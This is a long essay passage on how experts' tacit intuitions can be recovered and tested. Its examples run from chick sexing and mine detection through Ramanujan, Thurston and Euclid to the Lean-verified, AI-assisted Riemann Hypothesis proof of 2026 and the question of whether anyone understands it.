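The rule for chicks may be partly a replacement too. The professionals said they looked at the bead, but also that they matched each chick to a "type". One knew of 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think the shape of the bead explains a large part of what professionals do, and that they fall back on remembered types when the shape isn't clear. The correlation of 0.82 fits this account, but it would also fit if professionals matched every chick to a type, because a photograph that made a concave bead look convex could still mislead them.

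A hatchery can use a replacement rule as long as the rule sorts chicks correctly. But before the hatchery stops training people in the old method, it should test the rule on many rare chicks, since the old method may correctly sort some that the rule gets wrong.

In Staszewski's trial, a monitoring system recorded how each soldier moved the detector, so the researchers could compare his technique with what he had been taught. A soldier's success in finding nearly every mine supports the account of Rockwell's technique only if he swept as Rockwell did. If he swept some other way, the training still worked, but his success doesn't support the account.

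### When a learner fails with the rule

A good rule can fail because someone teaches it badly or because the learner is not ready for it. Ryle's weak chess player memorised sound maxims but could not apply them. When 11 army instructors had only three or four hours of practice in the experts' mine-detection technique, they improved less than soldiers trained earlier, particularly on mines with the least metal. Staszewski suspects the shorter practice was the main reason, though heavy rain also made the detector less reliable. The technique had already worked for other soldiers, so it would be unreasonable to blame it for the smaller improvement.

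Edwards and colleagues found a similar difference between learners. Surgical trainees performed better after training based on expert interviews, but two trials with medical students found no improvement in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that students need some surgical experience before they can use such detailed advice. Advice such as "stop if the tissue feels tight" doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the tissue normally feels.

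An investigator can find out whether the rule or the teaching is at fault by checking the learner's steps separately. With the chicks, the investigator could ask a novice to mark the bead in each photograph, say whether it is convex, and then name the sex. A novice who marks the wrong spot needs better instructions. If the novice finds the bead, describes its shape correctly and follows the rule, but still gets the sex wrong, the rule is wrong about that chick.

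## Recovering mathematicians' intuitions from their results

We can check a mathematician's hunches more conclusively than most experts' judgements, because a proof settles whether a hunch is right. But the proof may come decades later, from someone who uses ideas the mathematician never had, so it can be a poor guide to what prompted the hunch.

### What mathematicians mean by intuition

Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, called logic the instrument of proof and intuition the instrument of invention. He compared reading a proof to watching a game of chess. A spectator who knows only the rules can tell that each move is legal, but he doesn't understand the game until he sees why the player chose that move over the others. Similarly, a reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why anyone would have thought of it.

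Poincaré thought the word "intuition" covered several different things, including picturing an object, generalising from examples, and grasping how the whole numbers work. He trusted only the last to give certainty. Some continuous curves, for example, have no tangent anywhere, yet when people picture a curve as a line with some width, it seems obvious that every continuous curve has one.

Another French mathematician, Jacques Hadamard, tried to describe his own thinking. He reported that words disappeared as soon as he began to think hard about a problem, and that algebraic symbols did too unless the calculation was easy. His example was the ancient proof that there is a prime number greater than 11.

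| Step of the proof | What Hadamard saw |
|---|---|
| Take the primes up to 11, which are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 | A confused mass |
| Multiply them together to get N | A point some way from the mass |
| Add 1 to N | A second point just beyond the first |
| If N + 1 is not itself prime, it has a prime divisor, which must be greater than 11 | A place somewhere between the mass and the first point |

These images contain no information about divisibility. N + 1 is 2,311, which is prime, so it has no prime divisor in the place Hadamard saw. He said that the images reminded him how the steps fitted together, and that they had to be vague so as not to mislead him. So nobody else could learn how to prove the theorem from even a perfect report of what he saw.

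Hadamard also questioned mathematicians working in America, and nearly all of them reported vague images like his. But George Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them in his head, and George Pólya found that the decisive idea often came with a well-chosen word.

For *Why is Intuition so Important to Mathematicians but Missing from Mathematics Education?*, Burton (1999) interviewed 70 research mathematicians about how they worked. 83% recognised something important that one might call intuition, insight or instinct, and fewer than five rejected the idea completely. Burton raised the subject herself if they did not, so we can't tell how many would have mentioned it unprompted. The mathematicians also disagreed about what intuition was. One said that a feeling that a method would work was not intuition, because it came from experience, but others said their intuitions came from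 experience.

The more recent *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, by D'Alessandro and Stevens, defines mature intuition as the capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference about some subject. On this definition, a mathematician can't tell by introspection alone whether she has it, because reliability depends on how often her guesses are right.

Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, warn against treating any one mathematician's account as typical. They describe a survey in which Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians whether a short calculus proof was valid. Twenty-nine said it was, and 80 said it was not, for three different reasons. Some of the mathematicians may have read it too quickly, or counted a gap as harmless because they could fill it themselves. Mathematicians also disagree about whether a given proof is beautiful or precise. Since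 they disagree even about proofs they can examine, one mathematician's account of something as private as intuition is unlikely to hold for the rest.

Poincaré argued that when a mathematician turns her own vague idea into an exact definition, she can prove things about the object she has defined, but mathematics cannot prove that it is the object she had in mind. That question is even harder to settle when someone else supplies the definition after she has died.

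### What Thurston's papers did not pass on

The geometer William Thurston thought mathematicians' published work conveys very little of how they think. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1993) lists seven ways of understanding the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, and as what one would see by looking at the graph through ever stronger microscopes. He says the differences begin to disappear once people translate these ideas into formal definitions. Someone who reads only the definition therefore can't tell which of these ideas its writer had in mind.

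Thurston's first subject was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several important theorems and published the main ones in the usual style. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay out of it, because they believed he was solving everything. Thurston thought plenty of good problems remained. He blamed his papers, which gave his conclusions and top-level reasoning but assumed a background that few readers shared. He had also included hints, such as the remark that a quantity called the Godbillon–Vey invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation", but most readers found them mysterious.

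Other mathematicians could use the theorems in the papers, but reading them did not teach them to do what Thurston did, much as laboratories could not build a TEA laser from documents describing it.

When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining how he thought. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many wrote back that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true. So whether he could state an idea depended partly on what his listeners already knew. By the time he wrote the essay, many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject.

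The two episodes are not a controlled comparison. Thurston also held back theorems about three-dimensional spaces so that others could earn credit for them, and this may have attracted as many mathematicians as his explanations did. Hanna and Larvor add that he was defending himself. His essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for claiming results before publishing full proofs.

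Thurston's intuition about these spaces led him to conjecture that every three-dimensional space of a certain broad kind divides into pieces, each with one of a few standard geometries. He proved this for a large class of spaces. Grigori Perelman proved the rest in 2002 and 2003 by a different method from Thurston's, which used an equation that gradually smooths out a space's shape. Perelman's proof confirms that Thurston's conjecture was correct, but Thurston's notes are a better source for learning how he thought.

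### Ramanujan's mock theta functions

Srinivasa Ramanujan left no such notes about his last discovery. In 1920, shortly before he died, he wrote to the mathematician G. H. Hardy about 17 examples of what he called mock theta functions. He did not define them adequately or explain how he had found them.

Theta functions are infinite sums in a variable *q* that have unusually strong symmetries. They are early examples of modular forms, which are functions so symmetrical that their value at one point determines their values at infinitely many others. The only mock theta function that Ramanujan discussed in detail was

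f(q) = 1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

This sum gives a finite value whenever *q* is a complex number of size less than 1. Its interesting behaviour is near roots of unity, which are numbers that give 1 when raised to some whole-number power. The smallest such power is the root's order, so −1 has order 2 and *i* has order 4. As *q* approaches −1, the denominators approach zero and f(q) becomes enormous. Ramanujan found another function that grows in the same way:

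b(q) = (1 − q)(1 − q³)(1 − q⁵) … × (1 − 2q + 2q⁴ − 2q⁹ + …)

The function *b* is a modular form apart from a simple factor. Ramanujan claimed that it cancels the growth of *f* near every root of unity of even order 2*k*, so that *f* + *b* stays bounded when *k* is odd and *f* − *b* stays bounded when *k* is even. *Mock Theta Functions and Quantum Modular Forms* (Folsom, Ono and Rhoades, 2013) illustrates this with values near −1.

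| q | f(q) | f(q) + b(q) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.994 | about −1.08 × 10³¹ | 3.976 |
| −0.996 | about −1.02 × 10⁴⁶ | 3.984 |
| −0.998 | about −6.41 × 10⁹⁰ | 3.992 |

In the last row, two numbers with 91 digits before the decimal point cancel and leave a little less than 4. Folsom and colleagues also proved exactly what remains. As *q* moves straight outwards from zero towards a root of unity ζ of order 2*k*, the sum or difference approaches

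−4[ζ + (1 + ζ)²ζ² + (1 + ζ)²(1 + ζ²)²ζ³ + …]

with *k* terms inside the brackets. When ζ is −1 there is one term, and the result is −4 × −1 = 4, as the table suggests. When ζ is *i* there are two terms, *i* and −2*i*, and the result is 4*i*.

Ramanujan believed that no single theta function could cancel the growth of f everywhere, and this is what made it a mock theta function. He admitted that he had not proved this rigorously. Folsom, in *Asymptotics and Ramanujan's mock theta functions*, gives the definition that mathematicians now attribute to him, although he never wrote it in this form:

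- The function grows exponentially as *q* approaches infinitely many roots of unity.
- Near each root of unity, one can subtract some modular form, multiplied by a power of *q*, and leave a bounded difference.
- No single modular form works for every root of unity.

Ramanujan was very unlikely to have produced 17 such functions by luck, so it was reasonable to infer that he had a method or principle for finding them. But people could not infer that he was always right, because Hardy had found that some of Ramanujan's earlier claims about prime numbers were false.

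#### From Watson to Zwegers

G. N. Watson was the first to prove the claim about f and b. In 1935 he also published a formula that relates f to ω, another of the 17 functions. The formula resembles a symmetry of a modular form, but with an extra integral. Watson doubted that Ramanujan had known such exact formulas. They show that mock theta functions behave in a more complicated way near the roots of unity than theta functions do, so if Ramanujan had known them, he would have had less reason to be unsure whether theta functions could imitate mock theta functions.

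For decades nobody could explain how the 17 functions were related to modular forms. Sander Zwegers did so in his 2002 doctoral thesis. Ramanujan's functions are holomorphic, meaning that they are differentiable as functions of a complex variable. Zwegers found a non-holomorphic function to add to each of them so that the sum has the symmetries of a modular form. The added function's own lack of symmetry cancels the extra integral. Mathematicians now call the sum a harmonic Maass form, and regard a mock theta function as its holomorphic part.

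This theory explains why the 17 functions belong together, and it led to new results. For example, Kathrin Bringmann and Ken Ono found an exact formula for the coefficients of f. Michael Griffin, Ono and Larry Rolen used the theory to prove that Ramanujan's examples satisfy his definition. Until then, nobody had proved this for any of them, as Folsom notes by quoting the mathematician Bruce Berndt.

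Ramanujan probably did not have harmonic Maass forms in mind. Jan Bruinier and Jens Funke defined them only in 2004, and in the interviews published as *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* (2012), Berndt says that Ramanujan did not try to define his functions this way. Ramanujan described how the functions grow near roots of unity, whereas the modern definition is based on what one must add to make them symmetrical. Robert Rhoades showed in 2013 that the two definitions are not equivalent, so someone who adopted the modern one would classify functions by a different rule from Ramanujan's, even though both accept all 17 examples.

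The proofs do not settle how Ramanujan thought either. Folsom and colleagues proved the claim about f and b using ideas from Zwegers's theory, but *On three theorems of Folsom, Ono and Rhoades* (Zudilin, 2013) proves it by elementary means. Ramanujan did have at least one of the main tools in the first proof, an identity from his own "lost" notebook, which George Andrews found in a Cambridge library in 1976. A later paper, *Cone Vertex Algebras, Mock Theta Functions, and Umbral Moonshine Modules*, still notes that there is no explanation of how he discovered his examples.

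### Counting curves on the quintic threefold

In 1991 a group of physicists answered a geometry question that mathematicians had been unable to. The question was how many rational curves of each degree lie on a typical quintic threefold, a three-dimensional shape made up of the solutions of a degree-five equation in a four-dimensional complex space. A rational curve is one that formulas in a single variable can trace out, and the simplest are lines (degree 1), conics (degree 2) and cubics (degree 3). Nineteenth-century geometers knew that there were 2,875 lines. Sheldon Katz counted 609,250 conics in 1986, but the cubics were much harder.

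Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes relied on an idea from string theory called mirror symmetry. Two quite different shapes can give rise to the same physics, so a physical quantity that is hard to calculate from one shape may be easy to calculate from the other. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They chose a quantity that depends on the rational curves in the quintic, but that they could calculate from its mirror shape without counting any curves.
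2. By solving a differential equation for the mirror shape, they found that this quantity was 5 + 2,875*q* + 4,876,875*q*² + 8,564,575,000*q*³ + …
3. In terms of the quintic, each curve of degree *d* adds *d*³ to the coefficient of *q*ᵈ, and the same amount to those of *q*²ᵈ, *q*³ᵈ and so on.
4. The coefficient of *q*³ is therefore 27 times the number of cubics plus the number of lines. Subtracting 2,875 and dividing by 27 gives 317,206,375 cubics.

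The same reasoning gives (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250 conics, which agrees with Katz's count. But the physicists could compare their method with that count in advance, so the number of cubics, which nobody knew, was a better test.

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, counted the cubics by established methods, using a computer program. They got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure, and for a while the physicists seemed to be wrong. Then Ellingsrud and Strømme found an error in their program. The corrected program gave 317,206,375, the same number the physicists had found.

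They knew the physicists' answer when they found the error, and people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result is unwelcome. That bias may lead an investigator to stop adjusting a rough estimate once it comes close to the expected value, but correcting a program would hardly produce the same nine digits by chance. The two calculations had almost nothing in common, so their agreement was strong evidence that mirror symmetry was more than a lucky method for lines and conics.

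It still didn't explain why the method worked. Alexander Givental in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau in 1997, proved the formula for curves of every degree. Both proofs used symmetries of the larger space that contains the quintic and assumed nothing about string theory.

Unlike Ramanujan, the physicists had published their reasoning, but part of it used physical arguments that nobody could translate into exact mathematics. The later proofs explain why their numbers were right, but with different arguments. Maxim Kontsevich came closer to the physicists' own idea in 1994, when he proposed an exact mathematical relation between a shape and its mirror. That relation is also a later construction, since the physicists had no such statement in mind in 1991, but he was trying to make precise the correspondence they relied on.

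### What Euclid took from his diagrams

Euclid wrote out his arguments but did not say what a reader may infer from their diagrams. The first proposition of his *Elements* shows how to draw an equilateral triangle on a given line AB. Euclid draws one circle centred at A through B, and another centred at B through A. If C is a point where the circles cross, then AC and BC are both equal to AB.

None of Euclid's stated assumptions guarantees that the circles cross, but one sees in the diagram that they do. Many later mathematicians regarded such steps as gaps, and in 1899 David Hilbert published axioms for geometry that allow theorems to be proved without looking at a picture. Hadamard remarks that Hilbert's book nevertheless has diagrams on nearly every page, and has no doubt that Hilbert's sense of geometry guided him throughout.

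Yet readers used the *Elements* for about two thousand years without constantly making errors because of its diagrams. The philosopher Kenneth Manders inferred that Euclid and his readers were following an unstated rule. As Hanna and Larvor explain, he distinguished metrical information, such as whether two lengths are equal, from non-metrical information, such as whether a point lies inside a circle. A slight inaccuracy in a drawing changes the metrical information but usually not the non-metrical information. Manders argued that Euclid takes only non-metrical information from diagrams, which is why an argument can be sound even when its drawing is inaccurate. When Euclid claims that two lengths are equal, he gives a reason in the text.

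Jeremy Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma turned this idea into an exact set of rules in *A Formal System for Euclid's Elements* (2009). Under one of their rules, two circles cross if each passes through a point inside the other. In the first proposition, the circle around A passes through B, the circle around B passes through A, and each center is inside its own circle, so the circles cross at C. They showed that their system could closely reproduce Euclid's style of argument, and proved that, for statements of the kind Euclid considered, it yields exactly those that are true in the modern account of ruler-and-compass geometry.

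A famous fallacy shows why exact rules are necessary. In any triangle ABC where AB and AC differ, let O be the point where the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC. The perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC meet them at E and F. One can correctly prove that AE = AF and EB = FC. If E lies between A and B, and F lies between A and C, adding these lengths gives AB = AC, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

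E and F lie between those points in a carelessly drawn figure, but in an accurate one, one of them lies beyond the end of its side, so the addition fails. Whether a point lies between two others is non-metrical information, so a rule that let readers take any such information from a drawing would permit this error. Avigad, Dean and Mumma allow only information that follows from how the figure was constructed, which excludes the false positions of E and F.

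Euclid's proofs could fit these rules even if the rules did not guide him. Some evidence suggests that he was at least sensitive to the distinction behind them. He had many opportunities to read off a diagram that two lengths were equal, but he consistently argued for it instead. However, he often draws and discusses only one arrangement of the points when others are possible, while the formal system requires a proof that covers them all.

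People today also seem to make Manders's distinction without learning it as a rule. Hanna and Larvor describe an experiment by Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos in which very few mathematics professors accepted metrical inferences from graphs, but slightly more than half accepted non-metrical ones. The professors were judging arguments for a university class and might have been stricter about a research paper. The experiment makes it more plausible that someone could respect the distinction for a lifetime and never state it, though it can't show what Euclid thought.

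### When the Italian geometers were wrong

Ramanujan, the physicists and Euclid are famous partly because they turned out to be right. Anyone who considered only them would overestimate how far to trust mathematical intuition, because looking only at people who succeeded can make luck look like skill.

From the late nineteenth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others in the Italian school of algebraic geometry studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They relied heavily on geometric intuition, and much of what they discovered was correct. Enriques and Castelnuovo classified these surfaces, and in the 1960s Kunihiko Kodaira confirmed and extended their classification with modern methods.

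But members of the school also published false theorems. In 1946 Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. Wolf Barth constructed one with 65 in 1996. Severi also believed that he could describe certain families of points on any surface with a finite number of parameters. David Mumford proved in 1968 that this is impossible for many surfaces.

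Severi had a long record of real discoveries, and his confidence would not have warned him or his readers of a mistake. His work lacked a quick, independent way to find mistakes. By contrast, anyone with enough patience could calculate f(q) + b(q) near −1 and see whether it stayed small, and two groups could count the same cubics by different methods. The Italian geometers often checked an intuitive argument by asking whether it convinced people who had learned to see surfaces in the same way. A shared mistake could then survive for decades, just as two doctors who rely on the same misleading sign will confirm each other's diagnoses.

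The Italian geometers had also learned about surfaces mainly by studying examples, and an intuition built on the surfaces they could construct might easily fail for one like Barth's. Similarly, in Poincaré's example, the people who thought that every continuous curve had a tangent were usually right about the curves they could draw.

A false theorem or a bad proof can still come from a good intuition. In the early 1900s Enriques published an argument for an important theorem about families of curves on a surface. Poincaré proved the theorem by a different method in 1910, but Severi later found a serious gap in Enriques's argument, which Enriques spent years trying to repair without success. The repair required an exact way to reason about infinitely small movements of a curve, which Alexander Grothendieck supplied around 1960. In *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (2011), Mumford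 concluded that Enriques had the right ideas about these movements but did not know how to define them precisely.

If Mumford is right, Grothendieck's theory comes closer to what Enriques had in mind than harmonic Maass forms do to what Ramanujan had in mind. But Mumford already knew Grothendieck's theory when he read Enriques, and a familiar idea is easy to find in a vague passage. A historian could test his reading by looking at how Enriques used infinitely small movements in other arguments. If Enriques repeatedly drew conclusions that make sense only on something like Grothendieck's definition, he probably had the idea. If he used these movements in ways the definition forbids, Mumford has read too much into him.

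## Verified proofs whose ideas have not been explained

Ramanujan left true statements without proofs, and his readers had to work out why they were true. With some recent proofs, a computer has checked every step, but nobody can say what makes the whole argument work. The most famous is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code.

### Two proofs about sums of squares

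Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses an old fact about whole numbers to show that people want more from a proof than certainty. Five is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4², and the same is true whenever we multiply two sums of two squares. Ordinary algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check the formula by multiplying out both sides, but that doesn't explain where it comes from. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + b*i*, where *i*² = −1. The norm of such a number is (a + b*i*)(a − b*i*), which equals a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

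A student may know that the theorem is true because a teacher told her. She may also be able to follow the first proof line by line. If she has grasped the idea of the second proof, she can do something new with it, such as guess that √−2 would work in place of *i*, so that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. This guess is correct. For example, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1², 11 is 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4².

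Avigad argues that a theory of understanding should be a theory of abilities like this one, which an observer can test. He also describes Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris's proposal that understanding a proof means seeing it as carrying out a rational plan. Like Poincaré's spectator who knows only the rules of chess, someone who has checked every line may still not know the plan.

### What Lean certifies

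A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code so that a computer can check each step. Many mathematicians use Lean, which has a large shared library called Mathlib. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) explains that someone who cannot yet prove a step in Lean can write "sorry" and carry on as if it were proved. A finished proof must not depend on any step marked "sorry".

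A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks proofs by applying fixed rules of logic. If it accepts a proof that has no "sorry" and no added assumptions, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

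The kernel doesn't check whether the code states the theorem people care about. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. A small mistake in writing this down could produce a much easier theorem, so people have to read the definitions themselves. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. They did this before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit one.

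### What Scholze learned from checking his own theorem

In December 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were developing a way to use algebra on spaces such as the real numbers, where points can be close together. Much of this work depended on the theorem, which was about what they called liquid vector spaces. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, a post on the Xena Project blog, Scholze wrote that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and he still had some small doubts.

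Johan Commelin led a group that translated the proof into Lean, and Scholze answered their questions. Lean had verified the hardest part by the end of May 2021 and the whole theorem by July 2022. The group found no serious error, though one detail worried Scholze for a day. The proof used the infimum of a set of numbers, which is the greatest number that none of them falls below, but did not cover the case where the infimum is not in the set. Minor changes fixed this.

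Scholze also learned why his proof worked, which he said he had not understood when he asked for the check. The theorem involves regions that are not convex, so a straight line between two points in the region can leave it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), gives about 1.41. The proof used certain series with whole-number coefficients instead of the real numbers, and Scholze did not know why this was necessary. To check the proof, the group had to formalise a lot of convex geometry. This made him realise that the proof turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

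Scholze's experience shows that someone can write a correct proof without knowing its organising idea. The idea came from working out what each part of the proof needed, not from Lean, whose kernel only accepts or rejects what people give it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that mathematicians no longer have to write Lean code themselves, since AI can generate it. Someone who relies on AI can get the certificate without doing the work that revealed the idea to Scholze.

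### From a network's predictions to a theorem about knots

AI has also helped people find an idea before they had a theorem. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however someone bends the string. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Another, the signature, comes from a different branch of the subject. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby suspected that the two kinds were related but did not know how. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, describe how they found a connection:

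1. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% for guessing.
2. They measured how strongly each input affected the network's predictions. Three numbers mattered most: a length λ, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ.
3. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ is 16 and μ is 1 + *i*, then λ/μ is 8 − 8*i* and the slope is 8.
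4. They conjectured that the signature σ is about half the slope, with an error limited by the volume of the space around the knot: |2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂, for some constants c₁ and c₂.
5. Large collections of knots agreed with this conjecture, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke it.
6. They proved a corrected version, |2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / *r*³. Here *r* is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop.

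The network's predictions contributed only to the first two steps. The mathematicians used them to decide where to look, much as Biederman and Shiffrar used Carlson's circles on the photographs of chicks. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has argued that an ordinary statistical analysis would probably have done as well. If so, the network was less important to the discovery, but the theorem still holds. The failed conjecture fit many examples, but the collections did not include the kind of case that contradicted it.

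### The machine-produced proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced the release of 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) says the manuscripts cover nearly 400 families of problems. Many came with Lean proofs, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest, so each result has to be judged separately.

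Hadari and Koberda found sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections in many of the manuscripts. But they argue that a well-explained paper is no longer good evidence that the person who released it understood the mathematics. Mathematicians responded by holding seminars on individual results, writing their own expositions and looking for generalisations. Some complained that the release contained many answers and few new conjectures.

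On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. He published the Lean code with a four-page note. The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library, certified that the statement and proof were correct, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

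Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that is about 76,000 lines long and passed six kernels.

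These checks make it very unlikely that the proof is wrong. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, Singal (2026) describes a sceptic who claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a flaw, but says that, according to experts, everything has held up. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, followed by a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't imply that the institute doubts the proof.

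### How much of the Riemann proof people can explain

Alpöge did not claim to understand the whole proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said a machine-generated draft in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. He also said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them might make no sense.

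He could say where the approach came from. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement about the number of points on certain curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. So if each of N points is a zero repeated at least *m* times, then N × *m* ≤ D. For example, if the degree is 100 and each zero is repeated at least ten times, there can be at most ten points.

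Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros were repeated, but whole numbers have no derivatives. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge used a chain of transformations instead, and he credits Claude with calculating its length. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a related idea in the finished proof, which constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with limits on their size. In the simplest case of such a conflict, a positive whole number would have to be divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024, which is impossible.

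Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note on 2 December that sets out part of the argument. As Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describe it, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over primes and look at its value only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Give the value at *j*⁴ a weight of 4*j*³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power.
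2. Suppose that the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2. This zero would push the average of the weighted values above a certain bound.
3. Prove that the average never goes above that bound.
4. So there is no such zero. The zeros in question come in pairs on either side of 1/2, so there is none with a smaller real part either.

Holtz proves the second step but leaves the third to the Lean proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide has a gap in much the same place. It deduces the hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. So by early December mathematicians had a short account of why an inequality about primes would imply the Riemann Hypothesis, but understood much less about why the inequality holds.

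Longer accounts attempt to explain the whole proof. Root.cz mentions one of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević says it used its own AI system, Aleph, to write the first readable article covering the entire argument. AI helped to write all these accounts, including Holtz's note and Rubinstein's guide. Root.cz reports that nobody has independently reviewed the two longest in full. Lean checks a proof but not the commentary on it, so a fluent explanation of why the proof works could be wrong, as people's explanations of their own choices often are.

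### An idea or only a successful search

The proof may have an organising idea even if Claude did not use one to find it. Scholze found a correct proof without recognising its main idea, and Claude may have done the same. Or Claude may have tried so many routes that one worked, with no idea guiding the choice.

An earlier result gives some evidence of how Claude works. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that slightly more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros (leaving aside −2, −4 and so on) have real part 1/2. The previous record was slightly more than five twelfths. Anthropic says the result was a by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis itself. According to its record of the session, one instance of Claude sent written assignments to others during 54 hours of work. Each assignment required a test on a similar function for which the hypothesis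 is known to be false, because a method that also seemed to prove it for that function had to contain a mistake.

The session was clearly an organised search. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, traces the result to two tools that mathematicians had known for more than twenty years, and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. Claude may still have had an idea, since choosing the right two tools out of thousands is a large part of what mathematicians call insight. We could learn more from the failed attempts. If Claude was following an idea, its reasons for dropping one approach should also have shaped what it tried next, whereas the failures of a blind search should be unrelated to each other.

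Cutting the November proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 shows that most of the original code was unnecessary, but not that the rest has a single idea behind it or that people can find that idea more easily. Sernau and colleagues also posted a version meant to be readable, which is about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one.

An extension to new cases would be better evidence. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some other number systems. An independent check found that its code compiled but relied on three outside theorems, and somebody still has to confirm that the code states them correctly. If the extension holds up, the method is more than a trick that works for one family of functions. But if AI found the extension by another long search, people may be no closer to knowing why the method works.

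The most direct test would use Avigad's view that understanding is an ability. Number theorists could study a proposed explanation of the proof without the code or help from AI, and then predict which step should fail for a function whose hypothesis is false, or how long the chain of transformations must be in a new case. If their predictions were usually right, the explanation would have captured something that the proof depends on. If they were wrong, there might be no short idea to find, or the explanation might just be bad. People needed more than eighty years to explain Ramanujan's mock theta functions, so a few failed attempts would be weak evidence that no short idea exists.

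To test whether Claude itself relied on the idea, Anthropic could give a related problem to a copy of Claude with no record of the earlier work and see whether it soon tried a similar chain. Anthropic could also look inside the model for a representation of the idea and check whether altering that representation changed what Claude tried. Claude's own account of its reasons would be weaker evidence.

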